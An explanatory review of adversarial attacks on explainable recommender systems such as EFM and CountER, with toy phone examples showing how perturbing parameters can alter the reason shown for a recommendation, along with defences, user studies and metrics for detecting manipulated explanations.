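The shopper in the earlier phone example has interests of 4 for screen, 5 for battery and 3 for price. Phone A leads the list with 42 points. The target, Phone T, scores 2.5 on screen, 2.0 on battery and 4.5 on price, where a high price score means good value. Its total is 10 + 10 + 13.5 = 33.5, and the matching rule gives "price" as the reason. The attacker wants Phone T in first place with "battery" as its reason, because this shopper cares most about battery.

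| Change to Phone T | Screen | Battery | Price | Total | Reason | $L_{\text{rank}}$ | $L_{\text{reason}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 33.5 | Price | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Raise battery | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 43.5 | Battery | 0 | 0 |
| Raise battery, cut price score | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 33.5 | Battery | 8.5 | 0 |
| Raise all three | 3.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 43.5 | Price | 0 | 0.5 |

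Raising the battery score puts the phone in first place and changes the reason given for recommending it. Also cutting the price score returns the total to 33.5, so the phone keeps its original rank but gets the new reason. Raising all three scores puts the phone in first place with its original reason.

Raising all three features is also a smaller change than raising battery alone, with a norm of 1.44 rather than 2.0, although both add 10 points. An attacker who cared only about rank and had a small budget would therefore spread the change over several features, and the reason might well stay the same. Changing the reason too requires a larger perturbation for the same gain in score.

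A phone's battery score is also the same for every shopper, which limits how well an attacker can tailor it. For a second shopper with interests of 5 for screen, 2 for battery and 3 for price, the higher battery score raises Phone T's total only from 30 to 34, and the reason shown for the recommendation is still "price".

### Changing the scores in EFM

Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2024) observe that in recommender systems with feature-level explanations, the relationships between items and features largely determine both the recommendations and the explanations. But the same change to the feature scores can affect them differently, depending on how a model uses the scores.

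EFM computes its feature scores from learned factors, so perturbing the parameters can directly raise Phone T's battery score. The result depends on $k$, the number of features EFM considers for each shopper. In this example, the two phones have equal predicted ratings, and EFM displays only features that score at least 3.5.

With $k = 2$, only battery and screen contribute to the feature term. Raising the battery score from 2.0 to 4.0 lifts Phone T's feature term from 2.0 to 3.0, which is still below Phone A's 3.3, so the order of the phones does not change. But EFM now gives battery as the reason for recommending Phone T, which previously had no feature above the threshold.

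With $k = 3$, the feature term also includes price. Phone T's feature term rises to 43.5/15 = 2.9, which beats Phone A's 2.8. The order changes this time, but EFM still displays "price" as the reason because it picks the feature with the highest item score, and 4.5 exceeds 4.0.

A larger $k$ makes it harder to change an item's rank through one feature. In the thesis *Explainable Recommendation*, ranking quality on Yelp improved until $k$ reached 15 and stayed about level until 45. With $k = 15$, raising the battery score by 2.0 adds only 10/75, or 0.13, to the feature term. The same rise could still make battery the reason given for the recommendation, if it lifts the battery score above the phone's scores on the other 14 features.

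Changing shared parameters also changes other phones' scores. Suppose EFM has two explicit factors and the battery's row in $V$ is (1.0, 1.0). Phone T's factors are (0.5, 1.5) and Phone A's are (2.0, 1.0), so their battery scores are 2.0 and 3.0. The smallest change to the battery's row that raises Phone T's score to 4.0 is to add (0.4, 1.2), which also raises Phone A's score from 3.0 to 5.0. Under the simple totals in the table, both phones gain 10 points, so Phone A stays 8.5 points ahead.

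A change of (−0.8, 1.6) would raise Phone T to 4.0 and leave Phone A at 3.0, but it is about 1.4 times as long. With two factors, these two requirements fully determine the change. With 100 factors, an attacker could raise Phone T's score while holding at most 99 other phones' scores fixed, if the phones' rows of factors are independent. In a catalogue of thousands, some other battery scores would almost certainly change.

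The attacker could avoid this by changing Phone T's own row in $U_2$, but would then have to balance the effects on the phone's other feature scores and predicted ratings.

### Estimated scores in A2CF and fixed scores in CountER

Since A2CF keeps every score that comes from reviews, the easiest phone to promote is a new one with few reviews.

Suppose nobody has reviewed Phone T's battery and A2CF estimates its quality at 2.0. For a shopper browsing Phone A, Phone T's main advantage is price, which scores 3.0 × (4.5 − 3.0) = 4.5. Its battery is a disadvantage, scoring 5.0 × (2.0 − 3.0) = −5.0. If a perturbation raises the battery estimate to 4.0, the battery's score becomes 5.0 × (4.0 − 3.0) = 5.0, and A2CF lists battery ahead of price.

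Because the explanation compares two phones, the attacker could change Phone A's battery score instead of Phone T's. If Phone A's score were also an estimate, lowering it from 3.0 to 1.0 would give Phone T the same advantage of 5.0. To limit side effects, the attacker would change one phone's embedding rather than the shared battery embedding.

With CountER, the attacker can change only how strongly each feature affects the recommender's output, because the feature scores come from reviews. In a simplified recommender with one weight per feature, raising the battery weight would favor Phone A over the target, because Phone A has the better battery.

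Phone T beats Phone A only on price. With the other weights at 1, the price weight would have to rise to about 2.9 before Phone T ranked first. Tan and colleagues' method would then give "price" as the reason, because worsening the price score by one unit would reduce Phone T's total score the most.

For Phone T to rank first with "battery" as the reason, the screen weight would have to be below about 31% of the battery weight. For example, with weights of 0.2 for screen, 1 for battery and 1.6 for price, Phone T would score 33.6 and Phone A 33.0, and battery would have the largest effect. But these weights apply to every phone and every shopper, so they would reorder much of the catalogue. CountER's neural network is more flexible and might respond to Phone T's particular combination of scores, though all items share its parameters too.

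No one appears to have published a demonstration of a targeted parameter attack on a recommender's explanations. It is therefore unknown how large a perturbation such an attack would need on a real catalogue, or how many other recommendations it would disturb.

### Whether feature reasons influence shoppers

Even if an attacker could display "battery", the phone maker would benefit only if shoppers responded to it. Some of the most direct evidence on whether they do comes from EFM's online test, which *Explainable Recommendation* reports. The researchers used a plug-in for the Sogou web browser, which had more than 100 million users, to recommend products to people browsing electronics on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They chose users who had written about ten or more reviews and randomly divided them into three groups.

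One group saw feature-based reasons from EFM, another saw the generic reason "people also viewed", and the third saw no reason. A reason appeared only when the user moved the mouse over an item, so the researchers could count only the recommendations that people had examined. They also limited the comparison to 944 items that all three groups had seen.

| Reason shown | Recommendations examined | Clicks | Click-through rate |
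|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 15,933 | 691 | 4.34% |
| "People also viewed" | 11,483 | 370 | 3.22% |
| None | 17,265 | 552 | 3.20% |

Feature reasons led to about 11 more clicks per 1,000 examined recommendations than no reason did, while the generic reason made almost no difference. So the content of a reason seems to matter, not just its presence. The thesis reports p-values of 0.033 for feature reasons against the generic reason and 0.041 against no reason, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

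In a second test, an on-screen panel advised users for or against the product they were viewing. Users who also saw the reasons for this advice added the product to their cart in 6.43% of cases, compared with 5.12% for the group without reasons. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* describes the online results as showing an influence on purchasing behaviour, but the researchers measured cart additions because the browser could not record payments.

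The largest difference came from advice against a product. Users who saw a reason for that advice added the product in 72 of 2,902 cases (2.5%), compared with 541 of 3,290 (16.4%) for users who saw no reason. Taken at face value, this means a phone maker might gain more by getting EFM to show a weakness in a rival's phone than by getting it to show a strength in the maker's own.

The 16.4% figure is strange, however, because users in the same group added recommended products only 3.8% of the time. They were about four times as likely to add a product the system had advised against. They may have already planned to buy many of those products, or a few very active users may have skewed the result. The two groups had only 582 and 733 users, who averaged dozens of product views each.

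### From any reason to an altered one

The JD.com tests compared feature reasons with generic reasons or with no reason, but did not compare accurate reasons with altered ones. Phone T already has "price" as its reason, so changing it to "battery" would probably bring fewer extra clicks than adding a reason where there was none.

Users in the click test also saw a word cloud beside the short reason. It showed reviewers' comments about the product, with praise in green and complaints in blue. The cloud may have caused part of the increase in clicks. It could also have undermined an attack, because a shopper who read that Phone T had a good battery might have seen reviewers' complaints about that battery in the cloud.

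Zhang and Chen's survey, also titled *Explainable Recommendation*, describes two studies that come closer to replacing one reason with another. McInerney and colleagues (2018) built a system that learned which explanations each user responded to, and it outperformed the best fixed ordering of explanations. Zhao and colleagues (2019) generated reasons for song recommendations in a chatbot, and these attracted more clicks than hand-picked reasons. Both results suggest that the choice of reason can affect what users do, but neither study involved deliberately false product claims.

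Such claims could be tested by adapting an older study from the survey. Herlocker and colleagues (2000) gave participants 21 film recommendations, each with a different kind of explanation, and asked them to rate how likely they would be to see the film on a scale from 1 to 7. A similar experiment could show people the same phone with either the original reason for recommending it or an altered one. Recording what they chose would be better than asking what they would choose, since people do not always do what they say they will.

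An attack might also lose its effect over time. Zhang and Chen warn that people may lose confidence in an algorithm that gives obviously misleading explanations. A buyer who chose Phone T for its battery would discover within days that it was worse than described, and might then ignore the shop's explanations for other phones too.

### Persuasiveness ratings from language models

Testing explanations on people is expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. In *On the Relationship between Explanation and Recommendation*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2021) point out that work on explainable recommendation rarely examines the effects of explanations, mainly because each model produces its own kind and they are hard to compare. Their method ranks items and explanations together to find out whether particular explanations could make users accept more items. They take better recommendation performance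 as a sign of higher acceptance, which is a less direct measure than showing people different explanations and recording their choices.

*HF4Rec* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo instead of people to rate explanations, which were generated sentences rather than just feature names. The model rated 200 samples from each of four datasets, scoring informativeness and persuasiveness separately on a scale from 1 to 3. The persuasiveness question was whether an explanation could help users decide quickly, so a sentence that helped a shopper quickly reject a phone could in principle earn a high rating.

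Tang and colleagues also trained their explainer with rewards from a language model, so higher ratings may partly reflect a style that language models favour. The ratings are much weaker evidence about shoppers than the clicks on JD.com.

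## Training recommenders to keep their explanations under attack, 2024

A year after their attack test, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra published a defence that gives a recommender deliberately distorted feature scores during training, so that its explanations hold up better if someone later perturbs its parameters. They tested it on CountER and EFM with three datasets and concluded that it improved both models' explanations overall, with and without an attack. The detailed results are more mixed, and some settings made the explanations worse.

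### Distorting the item–feature matrix

Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) perturbs a model's parameters during training. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra perturb the item–feature matrix $Y$ instead. They calculate the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to every entry of $Y$, which shows whether raising that feature score would make the model's predictions worse or better. They then move each entry by a fixed amount $\varepsilon_D$ in the direction that makes the predictions worse:

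$$Y' = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(Y + \varepsilon_D\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_Y L),\; 0,\; N\bigr)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, as in the original FGSM for images. Clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above the maximum rating $N$ with $N$. The model then trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the distorted scores:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,L(\Theta; X, Y) + \lambda\,L(\Theta; X, Y')$$

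Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ weights the two losses equally, as He and colleagues did when they set APR's own $\lambda$ to 1.

This example adds a camera that nobody has reviewed to Phone A from the earlier examples, so the phone's camera score is 0. It uses $\varepsilon_D = 0.6$ and $N = 5$, and assumes that a higher score on any feature raises CountER's prediction. Lowering the phone's feature scores therefore increases the loss for a shopper who bought it, while raising them increases the loss for a shopper who did not.

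| Feature | Score from reviews | Distorted score, shopper bought it | Distorted score, shopper did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Battery | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Price | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Camera | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Clipping changes two of these scores: the screen would have reached 5.1, and the camera would have fallen to −0.6. With the shopper's interests of 4, 5 and 3, the distorted scores lower Phone A's total from 42 to 34.8, but the network must still learn to recommend the phone to this shopper. If one gradient covers several shoppers, their effects on each of the phone's scores add up, and the sign of the sum determines whether that score rises or falls.

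The camera's score of 0.6 is odd because the formula for $Y$ never gives a score between 0 and 1. Part of the training therefore uses scores that never occur in real data. This may do no harm, but it blurs the difference between a feature with no reviews and one with terrible reviews.

A small $\varepsilon_D$ can also allow a large total change. If every entry in a row of 105 features moves by 0.1, the change to the row has a norm of 0.1 × √105, or about 1.02. $\varepsilon_D$ is not directly comparable with the attack's budget, which limits the norm of a change to the parameters.

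### What the model learns from distorted scores

When $\varepsilon_D$ is small, the straight-line approximation gives

$$L_{\text{total}} \approx L(\Theta; X, Y) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_D\,\|\nabla_Y L\|_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute gradients, so training penalises a model whose loss changes quickly when feature scores change. To this level of accuracy, only the product of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon_D$ matters, so doubling either one has the same effect.

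This creates a conflict for CountER, which finds explanations by worsening a phone's feature scores until the phone leaves the recommendation list. Making the network somewhat less sensitive to those scores could make the explanations more stable, but if the network hardly reacts to them, CountER will find few explanations, and possibly none.

EFM's loss includes the squared error between its predicted feature scores and $Y$, so the step moves each review score away from EFM's prediction. Suppose reviews give Phone A's battery 3.0 and EFM predicts 3.3. With $\varepsilon_D = 0.6$, the distorted score is 2.4 and the error grows from 0.3 to 0.9. In general, if the error is $r$ and clipping plays no part, the mixed loss for one entry is

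$$(1-\lambda)r^2 + \lambda(r+\varepsilon_D)^2 = r^2 + 2\lambda\varepsilon_D r + \lambda\varepsilon_D^2$$

The final term is constant, so the defence amounts to adding a penalty on the absolute error. In the battery example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the pull toward the review score doubles. The unreviewed camera is an exception because EFM's predictions cannot be negative. If EFM predicts 1.5 for the camera, the step moves its score from 0 to −0.6, and clipping returns it to 0.

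For EFM, the defence mainly encourages a closer fit to the reviews. It is less obvious why this would protect the factors from later changes. The explanations may be better to begin with, so more of them remain correct after the same amount of damage. That would be useful to a shop, but it would not mean the model is less sensitive to the changes.

### Protecting parameters by perturbing data

The attack in the test changes the model's parameters, while the defence trains against changes to the data, but both kinds of change can have the same effect. In the simplified phone recommender, a battery weight of 1 and a score of 3.0 contribute 3.0 for each unit of the shopper's interest. Lowering either the weight to 0.8 or the score to 2.4 reduces this contribution to 2.4. Training that protects the model against the lower score should therefore also protect it against the lower weight, at least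 for this phone.

However, the defence imitates some weight changes poorly because it moves every score by the same amount. The same weight change that acts like a 0.9 drop in battery score for a phone scoring 4.5 has no effect on a phone scoring 0. The defence also does not perturb $X$, although CountER's network has weights for the user's interests too. The deeper layers have no feature scores to perturb, so the defence can affect them only through the first layer's output.

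Training against parameter perturbations would match the attack more closely, and APR already offered a way to do it. But if a model trained against a different kind of perturbation resists the attack, that result is more informative than resistance to the same noise it trained on.

### A fixed set of items to explain

The test used Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of CDs and Kindle books. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra trained each model with and without the defence, then applied a one-step FGSM perturbation to all its weights with an attack budget $\varepsilon_A$ of 1. They measured NDCG and explanation F1.

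In the 2023 study, a perturbation could change which explanations were scored. The 2024 test also corrected this weakness by explaining the same fixed set of items before and after the attack, so the two F1 scores describe the same user–item pairs.

With a fixed set, CountER's explanation is empty for any item the attack has already pushed out of the recommendation list, because no change is needed to remove it. Fixing the set keeps the sample the same when recommendations change, but damage to the ranking can still appear as damage to the explanations.

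### Gains on CDs and Kindle

The table shows explanation F1 after the attack for three cases in which the defence helped. CountER's defended scores are for $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Model and data | Attacked F1, ordinary training | Attacked F1, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CountER, CDs | 0 | 0.149 |
| CountER, Kindle | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| EFM, Kindle | 0.263 | 0.344 |

CountER's F1 on Kindle was about 0.37 without the attack. Under attack, the ordinary model kept about 4% of that score and the defended model about 27%, so the defended model still lost nearly three quarters of its explanation quality. The defence raised CountER's F1 under attack sixfold, but this is less impressive than it looks because the absolute gain was 0.083, almost the same as EFM's 0.081.

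The score of zero on CDs is puzzling if the attacked model was naming the wrong features, because even random features would sometimes match something the user praised. A zero makes more sense if CountER found no explanations at all, either because the attack had pushed the items out of the list or because the search failed. A shop would probably notice missing explanations but could easily miss a change from "screen" to "speaker". Reporting how many items received an explanation, alongside F1, would distinguish missing explanations from wrong ones.

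When neither model was defended, EFM kept much more of its explanation quality than CountER, but this doesn't establish that EFM is inherently more robust. The models differ in the number and scale of their parameters, so a perturbation of norm 1 may disturb one much more than the other. A fairer comparison would limit the perturbation's norm to the same fraction of each model's parameter norm.

The clean score of 0.37 also makes this a better test of explanation damage than the 2023 test, where CountER's explanations were already weak before the attack. On Kindle, the attack destroyed explanations that had often named the right features.

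### Settings that made explanations worse

On Yelp, CountER with a small amount of adversarial training ($\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1) had a lower F1 under attack than the model with no defence. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of this, since two networks trained on slightly different losses can end up with quite different weights. However, the result is harder to dismiss because it appeared at several neighbouring values of $\lambda$.

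Setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 ruined CountER's explanations on Yelp even without an attack. At that setting, the distorted scores have nine times as much influence on training as the real ones, so the network may have learned to ignore the feature scores that CountER needs for its search. Chen, Yeh and colleagues dropped the clean loss from APR without harming recommendations, but APR perturbs embeddings and leaves the training data intact.

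These failures make it hard to recommend a setting. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra tried several values of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon_D$, and reporting the best of several results tends to exaggerate a method's benefit. Suppose five settings are equally good, each with a true attacked F1 of 0.10, and chance typically moves the measured scores by 0.02. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 0.123.

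Chance variation of this size could not produce CountER's rise from 0 to 0.149 on CDs, and $\lambda = 0.5$ worked on both CDs and Kindle. This is fairly good evidence that the defence can help. There is weaker evidence that a shop could choose the right $\lambda$ in advance, because it would have to simulate an attack and hope that a real attacker used a similar one. Choosing $\lambda$ on one set of users and measuring the benefit on another would give a less biased estimate.

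### Attacks that improved EFM's rankings

In some of the 2024 tests, EFM's NDCG was higher after the attack than before it, even though the perturbation was designed to raise the model's loss. Both can rise together because the loss includes squared errors in predicted ratings and feature scores, while NDCG depends only on the order of the items.

Suppose a shopper would rate one phone 5 and another 4, and EFM predicts 4.0 and 4.1. The squared errors add up to 1.01, and the phones are in the wrong order. If a perturbation changes the predictions to 3.5 and 3.4, the squared errors add up to 2.61, which counts as a success for the attack, but the perturbation has also accidentally put the phones in the right order.

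Errors in the feature scores may also dominate EFM's gradient, as they may have for A2CF on Yelp in 2023. A rise in NDCG is therefore not a sign that EFM resisted the attack.

It also makes the defence harder to evaluate. If a defended EFM has a higher NDCG under attack than an ordinary one, part of the difference may come from the directions of the two models' gradients. Attacking the ranking loss alone would test the rankings better, and attacking the feature-score errors alone would test the explanations better.

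### Stronger attacks than one step

Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra did not test multi-step or targeted attacks. The missing multi-step test matters because Anelli and colleagues had shown in 2020 that multi-step attacks could do much more damage than single-step ones to recommenders trained with APR.

Outside recommenders, *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training, in which a model trained on one-step perturbations loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a few passes through the data. Meanwhile, its robustness to FGSM, a one-step attack, rises rapidly. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), accuracy on clean data stays high during this collapse. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and a one-step attack would therefore miss the problem.

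Nobody has shown that this happens to CountER or EFM. The 2024 defence differs from the usual case because it perturbs feature scores in training and then faces an attack on parameters. However, both its training and its only attack test use one-step perturbations. A simple check would be to run the attack in 10 or 25 small steps within the same total budget. *SORA* also reports a remedy from earlier work that takes little compute: starting each training perturbation from a random point.

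A targeted attack could make a large change to one score, such as the phone maker's attempt in the earlier example to raise Phone T's battery score from 2.0 to 4.0. Training with $\varepsilon_D = 0.6$ prepares a model only for small changes to many scores. The attacker could also look for a perturbation that changes the displayed feature without raising the loss much. The defence gives no direct protection against this because it penalises sensitivity of the loss.

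*Band Together* tests a recommender defence more thoroughly, although it measures rankings, not explanations. Its one-step and 10-step attacks perturb the image and text embeddings of 100 unpopular items, one item at a time, to try to push them into users' top-50 lists. On clothing data, an undefended MMGCN model showed a target item to 0.014% of users before the attack, 1.886% after one step and 9.035% after 10 steps, so testing with one step alone would greatly understate the danger.

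With adversarial training, the 10-step attack reached only 0.032% of users. The defence worked less well for another model, VBPR, on baby products, where the attack still raised the target's exposure from 0.621% to 1.544%. Adversarial training also lowered VBPR's ranking quality (NDCG) on sports products by about 12%, from 0.0319 to 0.0280.

Two features of that experiment would suit a test of explanations. The researchers set their training budget at 10% of the norm of each input embedding, so the budget scales with the embedding. They also varied the attack and defence budgets separately, from 2.5% to 10%, which shows what happens when an attack is stronger than the defence was trained for.

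### Defences in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the 2024 defence or a stronger defence designed for feature-level explanations. Research on related problems offers some ideas for what to try next. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a survey since updated with work up to 2025, compared several defences against fake users who promote an item. For matrix factorisation, APR cut the target item's ranking score from 0.055 to 0.026 without reducing overall NDCG. A version that sets a separate perturbation limit for each user cut it to 0.006.

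APR did not bring the same benefit to a recommender that learns from the order of users' past choices. It left the target's ranking score slightly higher, at 0.088 instead of 0.083. Zhang and colleagues suggest that parameter perturbations disrupt the reasoning of such models, and they prefer methods that detect fake users. Their comparison covers corrupted training data, not edited parameters, but it suggests that one kind of adversarial training may not suit every recommender. Parameter-level training seems worth trying on EFM because EFM is similar to matrix factorisation, but the case for trying it on CountER's network is less certain.

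Another approach would be to include the explanation in the training objective. *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Alohali, 2026) found that attacks on reviews and ratings could disturb both recommendations and explanations. The paper suggests adding a penalty when a model's explanations change, but does not test one. For EFM, such a penalty could require the highest-scoring feature to stay ahead of the next one by some margin after a perturbation. This would address the near ties that make a displayed feature easy to change, though it could also lock in a wrong explanation.

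## Measuring whether explanations have been manipulated

The 2023 and 2024 attack tests both scored explanations with F1, which gives only indirect evidence of manipulation. Someone who suspects tampering may want to know four things, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation match what the user praised? | Explanation F1 |
| Does it reflect the model's reasons? | Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency |
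| Has it changed? | Top-k overlap and rank correlation |
| Does it favour the target item? | Target exposure, and the match between displayed and preferred features |

### Changes that F1 misses

Suppose a shop recommends a phone for its battery, price, size, colour and camera, and the buyer's review praises only the battery. F1 is 1/3. An attack then replaces price, size and colour with speaker, weight and charger. Battery is still in the list, so F1 stays at 1/3, but only two of the original features remain, an overlap of 2/5. If the attack instead replaces only battery, F1 falls to zero while the overlap is 4/5.

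On Yelp, F1 depends on a single feature, so a perturbation could replace the other four for every user without affecting the score. The random noise that Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra added in 2023 may therefore have changed CountER's explanations even though it barely changed the F1.

Reviews are also a poor record of why a model recommended something. *FIRE* (2025), which studies textual explanations, criticises treating reviews as explanations because many contain vague sentiments or unrelated opinions. For example, a buyer may praise a phone's battery when the recommender chose the phone for its price.

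### Necessity and sufficiency

Tan and colleagues designed two scores that test an explanation against the model instead of the review. Both change the item–feature matrix $Y$ and recompute the user's recommendation list. The necessity test sets the features in the explanation to 0 for every item in the catalogue, and the explanation passes if the recommended item drops out of the list. The sufficiency test keeps those features and sets all the others to 0, and the explanation passes if the item stays in. If $M$ is the number of recommended items that received an explanation, then

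$$PN = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}\bigl[v \notin R^{-}_{u,K}\bigr], \qquad PS = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}\bigl[v \in R^{+}_{u,K}\bigr]$$

$R^{-}_{u,K}$ is the user's top-K list without the explanation's features, and $R^{+}_{u,K}$ is the list with only those features. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $PN$ is the probability of necessity, $PS$ is the probability of sufficiency, and $F_{NS}$ is their harmonic mean.

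If the catalogue contains only Phone A and Phone T from the earlier promotion example, and the list has room for one phone, the system recommends Phone A, which scores 42 points to Phone T's 33.5. The table shows tests of four possible explanations for this recommendation.

| Explanation | Totals without these features (A, T) | Necessary? | Totals with only these features (A, T) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
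| Battery | 27, 23.5 | No | 15, 10 | Yes |
| Screen | 24, 23.5 | No | 18, 10 | Yes |
| Price | 33, 20 | No | 9, 13.5 | No |
| Battery and screen | 9, 13.5 | Yes | 33, 20 | Yes |

If a recommender gave these four explanations to four shoppers with the same interests, $PN$ would be 1/4, $PS$ would be 3/4 and $F_{NS}$ would be 0.375.

"Battery" fails the necessity test even though it is CountER's single-feature explanation here. CountER worsens only Phone A's battery, whereas the test removes the battery feature from both phones, so Phone T loses points too. A low $PN$ therefore does not always mean that a feature was irrelevant.

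The scores also rank explainers differently than F1 does. On Amazon electronics, EFM's multi-feature explanations had a higher F1 than those of CountER without its mask, but EFM's $F_{NS}$ was 43.9%, compared with 96.7% for CountER. EFM scored 84.7% on sufficiency but only 29.7% on necessity, so most items kept their place when the features in its explanations were removed. The comparison favored CountER, because it searches for almost the same thing that the necessity test measures.

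### Faithful to a tampered model

Suppose an attacker triples the weight on price in the simplified recommender. Phone T now scores 60.5 and Phone A scores 60, so Phone T ranks first, and CountER gives "price" as the reason. Phone T would lose 20 to 33 without price and win 40.5 to 27 with only price. The explanation therefore passes both tests and correctly describes the tampered model, even though Phone T ranks first only because of the attack.

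Nguyen and colleagues explain that tests of this kind hold the parameters fixed because they are meant to describe how a given model behaves. They can catch an attack that makes the explanation stop matching the model's behaviour, as a similar test did with the heatmaps that Heo, Joo and Moon altered. They cannot catch an attack that changes the behaviour and the explanation together.

A shop could get around this by saving a copy of the original model and comparing its recommendations and explanations with those of the running model. In the example, the original model would not recommend Phone T at all. Ordinary retraining also changes recommendations, so the saved copy has to be the version that the shop believes it is running.

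### Fidelity measures from 2025 and 2026

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Recent work on fidelity mostly concerns explanations that name items from a user's history, such as films already watched, but the measures would also apply to explanations that name product features.

*Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (Baklanov, Bogina et al., 2025) criticises fidelity measures adapted from computer vision. These measures mix features that support a recommendation with features that count against it. They average over the user's whole history, although a shop would display only a few reasons. They also remove a fixed percentage of the history at each step, so a 10% step removes 2 films for one user and 50 for another. The refined measures use only supporting features and a fixed number of them.

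*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for four measures of this type. Suppose a model ranks a film first with a confidence of 0.80, and the explanation names three films the user has watched. Removing those three lowers the confidence to 0.20 and the film's rank to 15, while keeping only those three gives a confidence of 0.60.

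- DEL is the share of confidence left after removal, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Lower is better.
- INS is the share recovered from the three films alone, 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Higher is better.
- CDCG is $1/\log_2(1+\text{rank})$ after removal, which falls from 1 to 0.25. Lower is better.
- POS is 1 if the film is still in the top-K list after removal and 0 if not. For a top-10 list it is 0, the better result.

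DEL and INS could pick up damage too small to push an item out of the list, which $PN$ and $PS$ would miss.

Fixing the length matters because longer explanations pass a removal test more easily. In the phone table, neither "battery" nor "screen" is necessary alone, but the pair is. On MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues found that the explainer LXR pushed 76% of recommended items out of the top five by removing 10.8 past interactions on average, while another, ACCENT, pushed out 15% by removing one. An attack that makes CountER's explanations longer could therefore raise $PN$ without making them more accurate.

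### Overlap and rank correlation

The simplest measure of change is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ displayed features that remain after the perturbation. The Jaccard coefficient works better for explanations whose length varies, such as CountER's. It divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either explanation. In the earlier F1 example, the two explanations share 2 features out of 8, which gives 0.25.

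Rank correlation compares the order of all the features, including those the shopper never sees. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the two usual formulas for $d$ features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

In Spearman's $\rho$, $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ before and after the perturbation. In Kendall's $\tau$, $C$ is the number of feature pairs that keep their order and $D$ is the number that swap. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1. Instead of $\tau$, some papers, including *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), report the share of pairs that keep their order. The two are easy to confuse, but a share of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5.

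Neither correlation reliably shows how much the explanation a shopper sees has changed. Suppose a recommender ranks the 105 features in the electronics data and displays the top five. A perturbation moves the top five down five places and the next five up five places. Every displayed feature has changed, so the overlap is zero. But $\rho$ is 0.999 and $\tau$ is 0.991, because the other 95 features have not moved. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reports a milder version of this problem with images, where Spearman's correlation was often too high to match what people could see. It uses Kendall's correlation and top-k overlap instead.

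The size of the change in the scores can also be misleading. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) shows this with a model whose three most important features are originally savings, income and education. In one altered explanation, the score for income falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the score for spouse rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The L2 distance from the original is 0.58, and spouse replaces income in the top three, so the overlap is 67%. The other altered explanation is slightly further away, at 0.60, but keeps the same top three, an overlap of 100%. Measuring only distance would make the first explanation wrongly appear more stable.

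Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random sets of five features from 105 overlap by 4.8% on average. But if a mask limits explanations to features the user has mentioned, and the user has mentioned only eight, the average rises to 62.5%. An overlap of 60% between the explanations before and after an attack would then be no higher than chance.

High stability is not necessarily good, either. When Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra trained CountER on Yelp in 2024 with 90% of the weight on distorted data, its explanation F1 was 0.0100 both before and after the attack, close to the score of about 0.0093 expected from picking one of Yelp's 107 features at random. Their evaluation set was fixed, so they could have calculated overlap from the same runs, but they published only precision, recall and F1.

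### RobustExplain

*RobustExplain*, published in January 2026, directly compares explanations before and after a perturbation. The explanations are sentences written by large language models, and the perturbations change the user's history, not the model's parameters. The results therefore measure sensitivity to noisy data and are not evidence about parameter attacks.

The researchers created 200 synthetic products and 100 synthetic users, and used 20 of the users for evaluation. They altered each user's history in five ways: adding random interactions, shuffling their order, adding interactions from categories the user rarely chose, replacing some interactions with ones from other categories, and deleting details such as ratings. They applied each alteration at five levels of severity, which gave 500 pairs of explanations per model.

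The score for each pair is a weighted average of how similar the two explanations are in words, keywords, phrasing and length. On a scale where 1 means no change, the four models scored between 0.492 and 0.532. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored about 8% higher than the two smallest. Its explanations changed least in length (0.742) and most in phrasing (0.405).

These scores are hard to interpret because *RobustExplain* reports no comparison between two explanations of the same unaltered history. A language model can word the same reason differently each time. The average score fell only from 0.533 at the mildest level to 0.524 at the most severe, where the alterations could replace up to half of a user's interactions. If the alterations caused most of the difference between explanations, the score would probably have fallen further. Much of the gap between these scores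 and 1 may therefore be ordinary variation in wording.

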